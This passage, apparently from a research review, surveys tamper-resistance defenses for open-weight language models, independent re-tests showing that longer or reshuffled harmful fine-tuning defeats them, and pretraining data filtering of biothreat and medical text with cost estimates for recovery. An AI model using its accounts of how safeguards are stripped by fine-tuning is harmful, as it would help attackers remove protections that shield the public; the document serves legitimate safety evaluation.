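$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

D_h is a set of harmful requests and answers. The minus sign means that training pushes the harmful loss up, and R_purge penalises any useful structure in the model's internal states as it processes D_h. In RepNoise, this penalty pushes those states towards random noise in every layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, who introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising* (2024), argue that raising the harmful loss is not enough by itself, because a model can stop producing harmful text while its internal states still carry the information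 needed to produce it.

The RepNoise paper tested versions of Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning them on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights) and scoring their answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74, and a version trained without the noise penalty scored 0.70 to 0.77. The RepNoise model scored only 0.12 or 0.13. Training on 10,000 extra refusals gave no protection.

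In the third template, the developer attacks the model itself during training:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

SimAttack is a short run of harmful fine-tuning, θ′ is the weights it produces, and R is a penalty that depends on how the attacked copy behaves. The choice of R determines the defense's strategy. Booster uses anchoring. It simulates one harmful step and penalises any fall in the harmful loss. CTRAP uses self-destruction. It also simulates one step, but trains the attacked copy to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token.

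The fourth template has no simulated attack. It ties harmful learning directly to damage elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

D_c is a set of ordinary examples, and L_couple is low when progress on D_h means losing ground on D_c. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this with gradients. Let *g_h* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g_c* the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. An attacker's small step of size η then changes the capability loss by about

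$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta \, \lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_c \rVert \cos(g_h, g_c)$$

Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and η is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.5, the harmful step also improves ordinary performance, lowering L_c by 0.03. If SEAM has brought the cosine to −0.5, the same step raises L_c by 0.03. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from how the gradients change when the weights move slightly. They also raise the harmful loss before release, so that an attack takes more steps and does more damage along the way. In their tests, weak attacks left the model harmless and strong ones made it collapse.

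SDD creates a similar coupling through its training data alone. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers, in the hope that undoing this behavior will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The templates simplify the methods. For instance, every template contains a separate term for ordinary capability, but Vaccine and SEAM train on refusals without one. All four methods share the feature that matters most for durability, which is that the developer optimises for specific conditions that nothing maintains as the weights move after release. These conditions are disturbances of a certain size, the model's internal states at the time, a simulated attack of a certain length, or gradients measured at the weights about to be released. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that an attacker could get past such defenses just by continuing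 to train.

### How TAR simulates attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) uses the third template but simulates much longer attacks than Booster or CTRAP do. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They built one version to protect a model's refusals and another to keep out knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

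1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. This can be refusal training or, for dangerous knowledge, unlearning that scrambles the model's internal states on the subject.
2. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, using an attack drawn at random from a prepared set.
3. A "tamper-resistance loss" measures how far the attack succeeded. It is low if the attacked copy is still safe.
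4. The developer calculates which change to the attacked copy's weights would lower this loss, and makes that change to the original model. When there are several simulated attacks, the developer averages their results.
5. The same update includes a correction that preserves the original model's predictions and internal states on harmless text.
6. The developer discards the copy and starts again from step 2. The knowledge version went through 750 of these rounds and the refusal version through 100.

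In step 4, TAR treats the distance the attack moved the weights as fixed. This is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace how every small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. For example, suppose a model has one weight, at 2.0, and an attack moves it to 1.5. If the tamper-resistance loss is the squared distance from 3, it is 2.25 at that point, with a slope of −3. At a learning rate of 0.1, the developer moves the original weight to 2.3. If the next attack also lowers the weight by 0.5, it ends at 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. The shortcut is inaccurate to the extent that an attack starting from 2.3 moves the weight by a different amount.

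The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success maximising entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, than with a version of maximising the attacker's own training loss. In that version, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell again. If a model gives four possible answers 25% each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one answer 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred answer.

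The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions in WMDP. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, close to guessing, and the score averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Four other methods of suppressing the knowledge also lowered the score before the attacks, by varying amounts, but averaged 61% to 66% afterwards. TAR also lowered the model's score on the rest of MMLU from 67% to 55%.

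The refusal version worked less well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. The method also lowered conversation quality, measured before any attack, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### The 2024 re-tests

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which repeated the tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models their inventors had released. They began with small changes to the RepNoise test. The original code presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order every time, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

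TAR had the same weakness. Three attacks were rerun five times each. In the original tests, two of them had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best try for each attack raised it above 60%. An attacker can keep the best result, so one success is enough. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

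Other small changes had effects just as large. The attacks became more reliable against both defenses when run with a standard training program instead of the inventors' own. TAR's resistance to some attacks seemed to come from the first few updates, which were so large that they damaged the model. A minor adjustment to the training schedule largely prevented this damage. One early TAR model appeared to answer biology questions no better than chance, but it scored above 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed that problem but became more cautious in answering harmless biology questions.

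The most informative tests fine-tuned models on harmless data. After RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that the method was supposed to leave alone restored much of its score on the biology questions. Harmless text can't have supplied the missing information, so both methods hid information that they were meant to remove.

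Qi, Wei and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks in the version of their paper public at the time used LoRA, so the average barely reflected this weakness. In that version they claimed that TAR resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and in the current version they claim hundreds.

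### Seventy-two longer attacks

These re-tests covered two defenses and mostly changed details of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same but extended it. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning) to four chat models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). They attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models the same way for comparison.

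Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, for a total of 3,375 updates. At 21 points in each run, the researchers used a StrongREJECT grader to score the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests and measured its ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one at release, and the average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372. The count of 72 includes a rise of only 0.022 as well as one of 0.520, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with undefended models. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, none of the defenses made a practical difference. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

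Results for the other models varied more. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright on Llama 2, as the model became both more harmful and more capable. Zephyr with CTRAP became harmful again but lost 13% of its original ability score. That is slightly more than the 10% loss TamperBench allows, though the two figures come from different exams. CTRAP therefore gave some protection, but the loss was much smaller than the collapse it was designed to cause.

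VAA on Qwen3 produced something like a collapse, although its designers intended anchoring. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as the model deteriorated. By the end, the model scored about as well as guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would have gained very little.

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. The defense held for the whole experiment, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model had lost more than a third of the undefended Zephyr's ability score of 0.664 before anyone attacked it. Some of its apparent safety may come from this lost ability, since StrongREJECT gives poor answers low harmfulness scores. Zloczower and colleagues note that they can't tell whether VAA would hold against a longer attack.

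Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same dataset, so the exact rankings may not be reliable. The researchers also left out RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, so they tested no defense from the second template, and SDD was the only one from the fourth. Hossain and colleagues fill part of this gap with TamperBench, for which they trained seven defenses into Llama and Qwen models using the inventors' default settings. After malicious fine-tuning, models defended with Booster or SDD had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended models' average. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. A variant of Vaccine lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet these models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks.

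### Who moves last

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose a defense before release, while the attacker decides how long to train after getting the weights. The developer can simulate longer attacks, but the attacker can always train for longer than the developer simulated. They cite earlier advice that, when testing machine learning defenses, doubling the number of attack steps should not make the attack more successful, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

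Defending a model also takes far more computation than attacking it. TAR runs 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 steps before any savings from shortcuts. The attacks in its main tests run for 500 steps, so the defense takes 96 times as many.

This argument shows only that preparing for attacks up to a certain length can't guarantee safety against longer ones. A longer attack may still require far more training. If a defense raised the training needed for recovery from an hour to a year, moving last would be of little use to most attackers. Researchers designing these methods have generally aimed for something like this. Rosati and colleagues count a defense as viable if an attack takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the original pretraining compute, since such attackers could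 train an unprotected model of their own.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also concede that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a well-stated claim of durability to the rating on a safe. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Delay is also less useful for protecting a model than for protecting a safe. Fifteen minutes helps the owner of a safe because an alarm may bring someone in that time. No one is watching a downloaded model, so a delay uses up the attacker's time and money without raising the chance of being caught. The first person to succeed can also share the altered weights, so nobody else has to repeat the work. To prevent serious misuse, the delay therefore has to be longer than the best-resourced attacker will tolerate even once.

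Current defenses do not come close to that. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the inventors of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result to hold up in outside testing is several hundred. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that such defenses can also fail without any fine-tuning.

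Delay is more useful when something other than the attacker's patience limits the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can cap the number of steps and screen the data, and Huang, Hu and Liu designed Vaccine for that setting. With open weights, delay probably helps mainly when people damage a model's refusals by accident or try only briefly to remove them. Against the weak attack that Hossain and colleagues also used on Booster, a tuned version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness after the attack from 0.39 to 0.22. A developer would have to weigh that benefit against the loss of ability, which for the original TAR averaged almost 11 points on MMLU across its three subjects.

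## Removing biothreat-related text before training: the Deep Ignorance models

A developer can remove dangerous text before pretraining instead of suppressing what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens raised the filtered models' scores, but not to the level of the unfiltered model. A run of that length may cost only about $50.

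### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers wanted to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning published biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to making biological weapons. Their main corpus held 410 million web documents, too many for people to read, so they built a two-stage filter in which a quick check could clear most documents and a slower one could examine the rest.

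The low-compute filter checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms and flags any that contain at least two. To build the list, the researchers had a large language model extract terms from about 15,000 research papers that experts had labelled as proxy knowledge, then review each term individually. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers. More than 91% of the web documents passed without being flagged.

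The slower check is a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a flagged document is to contain proxy knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same information could appear on the web as a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers in those forms. They also set a strict threshold: the classifier removes a document if it rates any part of it as more than 1.05% likely to contain proxy knowledge.

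A developer can also use the keyword list without the classifier. This strong filter removed every document the list flagged, about 35 million, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Most of these were probably harmless. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms. That set contained a lot of biology, so the rate on the web could be quite different. A more lenient version of the full filter, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share, only about one in nine of the documents removed by the strong filter contained proxy knowledge.

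Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building both stages of the filter and applying them to all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as many. The strong filter took less computation, since looking up keywords needs no graphics processors. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it should be an even smaller share for a developer who trains a larger model on the same corpus.

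### Filtered models and an unfiltered twin

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. The other 50 billion came in a final phase, called annealing, with a larger share of scientific papers and examples of instructions. For one model, the researchers used the strong filter in both phases. For another, the weak-filter model, they used only the keyword list on the web text, but in the annealing phase they kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless. As a result, they removed 4.96% of the annealing documents instead of 9.36%.

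The researchers trained an otherwise identical model on all the text. The filtered models had slightly less text, so they saw a little of it twice to reach the same number of tokens. Because so little else differed, any large gap in scores is very likely due to the filtering. Some companies had reported filtering their data for safety, but according to EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, none had published a precise measure of its effect.

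None of the pretrained models had refusal training, so a low score reflects missing knowledge rather than refusals. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the exam they planned to use, and used the rest of their available computing power for filtering experiments.

### An exam that models could guess

The exam was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues had also used to test TAR. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 harmless multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering.

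A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They also gave three other language models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. For example, suppose a question asks why bakers rest their dough, and the options are "to cool it", "to dry it", "to let the gluten relax so that the dough stretches without tearing" and "to remove the salt". Most people would pick the third option even without seeing the question.

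If filtered models can guess well, the exam will make filtering look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the questions they removed and 43% on the rest.

Some of the discarded questions probably did test knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 percentage points, compared with 9 points on the questions that remained. If the discarded questions had measured only skill at guessing, removing biology from the training text should have changed that score little. The shorter exam may therefore understate how much knowledge the filter removed.

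A second version of the exam, the cloze version, hides the options from the model. The researchers gave the model each question and calculated how probable it considered each of the four answers, counting the most probable one as its choice. Longer answers have lower total probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the score is an average:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

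Here *n* is the number of tokens in answer *a*. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.4 each. The short answer has a total probability of 0.1 and the long one only about 0.026, but their average scores are −1.15 and −0.92, so the long answer scores higher. Random guessing still gives 25% accuracy. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense unless the options are visible ("Both A and C", for instance).

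The filtered models had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, but that can't explain why they scored lower than the unfiltered model. The researchers gave the weak-filter model and its unfiltered twin extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed anything the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868-question exam, and the gap stayed at about ten.

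### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues defended copies of the unfiltered model by tuning them after pretraining. They chose circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering better than other methods in an earlier study. They left out TAR because it needs a lot of computing power and other researchers had found problems with it.

Circuit breaking changes a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads. The researchers trained small LoRA adapters at six of the model's 32 layers, using one set of harmful texts and one set of benign texts. The adapters learned to keep the states for benign text as they were and to turn the states for harmful text until they were at right angles to the originals.

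In two dimensions, a state of (3, 4) might become (4, −3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the two states are at right angles. The new state is as long as the old one but has no component in the old direction, so later layers that relied on that direction get nothing useful from it. The information may still be in the weights, and it would become available again if the adapters stopped working.

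In latent adversarial training, a program searches at each training step for a change to the model's internal states that would bring back the unwanted answer. The model then learns to withhold that answer with the change in place. Vaccine does something similar for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking and ran four search steps for every training step.

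### Scores before tampering

Filtering brought the models down to the level of guessing on the cloze exam, but not on the multiple-choice one.

| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Cloze, 1,076 questions | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

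The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on multiple choice, and the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. They may have been using general biology to rule out wrong options, or exploiting shortcuts that the researchers had failed to remove from the exam. Two other combinations of the filter stages gave similar results, 35% to 37% on multiple choice and 25% to 26% on the cloze exam, so the effect doesn't depend on a single lucky training run.

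The loss of general ability was small. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points and its average benchmark score, which also covers common sense and reading comprehension, by half a point. The weak-filter model's average was higher than the unfiltered model's, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. This gain is therefore weak evidence that removing biology text improved the model.

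Circuit breaking and filtering would be about equally effective if nobody could change the weights. Circuit breaking was slightly more effective than filtering on multiple choice and slightly less effective on the cloze exam. It was also more effective when the researchers put 16 solved questions in the prompt. Filtering was more effective on average against text strings that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers.

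The unfiltered model is a weak baseline because it scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze exam. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already available to download, scored 46% on that exam and 65% on multiple choice, so even the unfiltered model would have added little to what people could already get.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training.

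Circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, as RepNoise and TAR did in 2024. Filtered models don't regain it when fine-tuned on unrelated text, which is the study's best evidence that the knowledge is absent rather than hidden. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing subject by accident, and someone with no relevant text can't restore it by fine-tuning on other material.

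### After 305 million tokens

The adversarial test used expert-selected papers on biothreats. This favored the attacker, because the exam questions came from the same body of papers. The researchers fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, going through the papers twice. The longest run they found in earlier studies that tried to draw out this kind of knowledge by fine-tuning was 3,000 steps.

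All the models improved. Those defended by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the run. The filtered models improved more slowly and, according to the EleutherAI post, were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien (2026), the paper's first author, described them as "still well below the no-filtering baseline".

The original researchers found that, with the methods they tried, training on 305 million tokens only partly recovered the filtered models' lost performance. How much training full recovery would take is still unknown. Some later descriptions of this result are inaccurate. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens, which implies that this amount is enough. Casper said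 in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, since the filtered models did learn some of the subject.

An attacker may need less fine-tuning to restore the removed knowledge than the graphs suggest. They show the average of four fine-tuning runs, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA. An attacker would keep only the best result, and the LoRA runs may have lowered the average if the adapters were too small to learn a whole scientific subject.

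Other studies agree that filtering lasts longer than controls added by tuning, but they differ on how long it lasts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same ranking for medical knowledge when a developer removes single words instead of whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, call filtering "substantially more durable" than unlearning, yet they needed only 100,000 tokens of training to make a filtered one-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Predicting the wording of medical papers is probably easier to learn than answering questions about their content, which may explain part of the large difference in results.

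Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models learn more slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models disappear or reverse in short fine-tuning runs on the same released models, without changing what either model had learned (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). Missing information may therefore not be the whole explanation.

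O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose training data other researchers had filtered to remove toxic text. The filtering did not consistently help, perhaps because a model does not need precise facts to be abusive.

### The $50 estimate

The fine-tuning run was very small compared with pretraining:

$$\frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00055 = 0.055\%$$

The developer trained on about 1,800 tokens for every token used in the attack. Because the model is the same size in both cases, each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the attack should need about 0.055% of the pretraining compute.

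In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours. Maiwald and colleagues took this to cover all four runs, which averages 8.5 processor-hours each. They allowed 10 processor-hours for a run that updates all the weights, at $5 per processor-hour.

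The original wording is ambiguous, and the price would be $170 if each run took 17 hours. Pretraining one model took about 15,600 hours on H100 processors, and 0.055% of that is just under 9 hours. The lower estimate is therefore plausible if fine-tuning on two processors is nearly as efficient as pretraining on a large cluster. Both costs are far below the $476,000 computing contract that covered the project's pretraining runs.

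Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues' training run, which would cost $50 on the lower estimate, left the filtered models behind the unfiltered one. Closing the rest of the gap would cost more, though that run alone doesn't show how much. If it took ten times as much training, the price would be $500 on the same estimate, which almost anyone with a serious purpose could still afford.

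O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the tuning methods they compared it with, but breaking it can still cost less than $100. Outside testers have broken most tuning-based defenses within several hundred steps. At $50 for 10,000 steps, a 500-step attack costs $2.50, and a defense that lasted ten or twenty times as long would cost $25 to $50 to break.

In the version published at the ICLR machine learning conference, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". They think an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training data. The makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts.

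The $50 estimate leaves this out because Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They note that some people also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Neither research group measured how much either obstacle would slow an attacker. The $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost of data, because it also paid for writing exam questions and for work on chemical and cyber weapons. But the WMDP papers are a harmless stand-in for material on dangerous methods, which would probably be harder to collect. How well filtering protects against a determined attacker therefore depends mostly on how scarce the data is, and the developer has little control over that once the information is public.

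### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false information about a subject would slow its later learning more than only leaving out true information would. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the missing subject in two ways. One version changed technical details in ways that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced most of the content with nonsense based on school biology. The researchers then mixed each set of documents into the training data for a strongly filtered model's annealing phase.

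The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice exam. They did not help on other measures, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the documents made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped the models guess. They also think the rewriting was too haphazard to create any consistent false belief, because a model altered each paper separately and one paper's errors might contradict another's.

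The failure is stronger evidence against this way of producing false documents than against implanting false beliefs in general, which Anthropic had earlier reported doing with some success. Still, a developer who tried it would risk giving false information to people with ordinary questions about biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no gain that would justify that risk.

### Text supplied in the prompt

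A filtered model can still read information supplied in its prompt. To test how well it uses information it never learned, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject filtered out of the training data. They gave each model the questions alone (a closed-book exam) and then with the relevant abstract in the prompt (an open-book exam).

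The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book exam but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book exam. The EleutherAI post suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because background knowledge helps a model interpret the text. The open-book exam is an easy case, since every abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading. A model searching the web would have to find the right document first.

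Circuit breaking does better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed the open-book exam too. The combination was also better than filtering alone against prompts containing solved questions and against changes to the model's internal states. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Ordinary fine-tuning is enough to undo circuit breaking, so someone with the weights can remove that protection and then supply the missing information in the prompt.

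This limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a library of the documents it filtered out. A vaccine researcher could then get help that other customers could not. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the documents can supply them and get the same help.

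In 2025, the researchers played down the danger of users supplying the model with relevant documents, reasoning that anyone who could find the documents could simply read them, so the model would add little. O'Brien withdrew this argument in autumn 2026, writing that he had based it too heavily on what chatbots could do at the time. He knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who already has the right papers could gain a lot from a model that can work through them and act on them.

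O'Brien also worries that the study gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies may treat it as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. One possible reason, which a reader raised in reply to his original summary, is that a model with strong general knowledge and reasoning might work out the missing facts. The Deep Ignorance models answer fewer than half of the 868 multiple-choice questions correctly even without filtering, so they are too weak to show whether that would happen.

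## Removing medical knowledge: filtering single words and suppressing it during training

Deep Ignorance deleted whole documents, most of them probably harmless. Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on document filtering, using medical knowledge as the target. One deleted only the medical words, while the other deleted medical documents and also trained the model to predict medical text badly. Both controls withstood more fine-tuning than document filtering did, but even the more durable one failed, by the researchers' own measure, after fine-tuning about one ten-thousandth the size of pretraining.

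### Why medicine

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are too weak to show measurable dangerous abilities, and the researchers couldn't afford much larger ones. Small models do learn some medicine, though, and good tests of it already exist, including questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Medicine is also closely related to biology, so researchers can check whether removing medical knowledge damages knowledge of biology. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of biological weapons without harming vaccine research would also have to separate closely related subjects.

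Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medical, but left out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and healthcare policy. They based this boundary mostly on what the exams cover.

### Labelling single words

To filter single tokens, a developer needs a label for each one. Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into thousands of separate signals, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Anthropic's Claude models describe its signals and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600 signals.

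They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these signals were far above their average strength. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the signals, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The extension is meant to catch whole medical phrases, such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical by itself.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a far smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the sentence is about a disease or a computer. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

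Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. For example, the classifier might flag only "amoxicillin" in the sentence "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin and sent her home". With *loss masking*, the model still reads the word but isn't trained to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something about amoxicillin by using it to predict the words that follow.

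### What document filtering wastes

In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering out whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical tokens in most of the documents it keeps.

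The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on text after filtering out 3% to 50% of the tokens. They measured each model's prediction loss on medical and biology papers. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology text.

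In models with 1.8 billion parameters, both kinds of filtering lowered scores on the two medical exams to about chance, without noticeably hurting performance in subjects outside biology and medicine. The two methods differed more clearly in written answers. When the models were asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model's answer still included contaminated food, alongside several errors, while the answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

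Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical. Large enough models can still learn most other subjects from what remains, although the researchers found that removing more data lowered general performance.

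### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The study's most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine for the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about 30. Rathi and Radford first plotted the medical loss of unfiltered models against the compute used to train them, which gives roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. They then used the line to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at medicine as the filtered one:

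$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute needed to train an unfiltered model to the same medical loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts an unfiltered model's medical loss by 10%. If a filtered model's loss were 17% higher than that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, its slowdown would be about 30. If its loss were 50% higher, the slowdown would be about 7,000.

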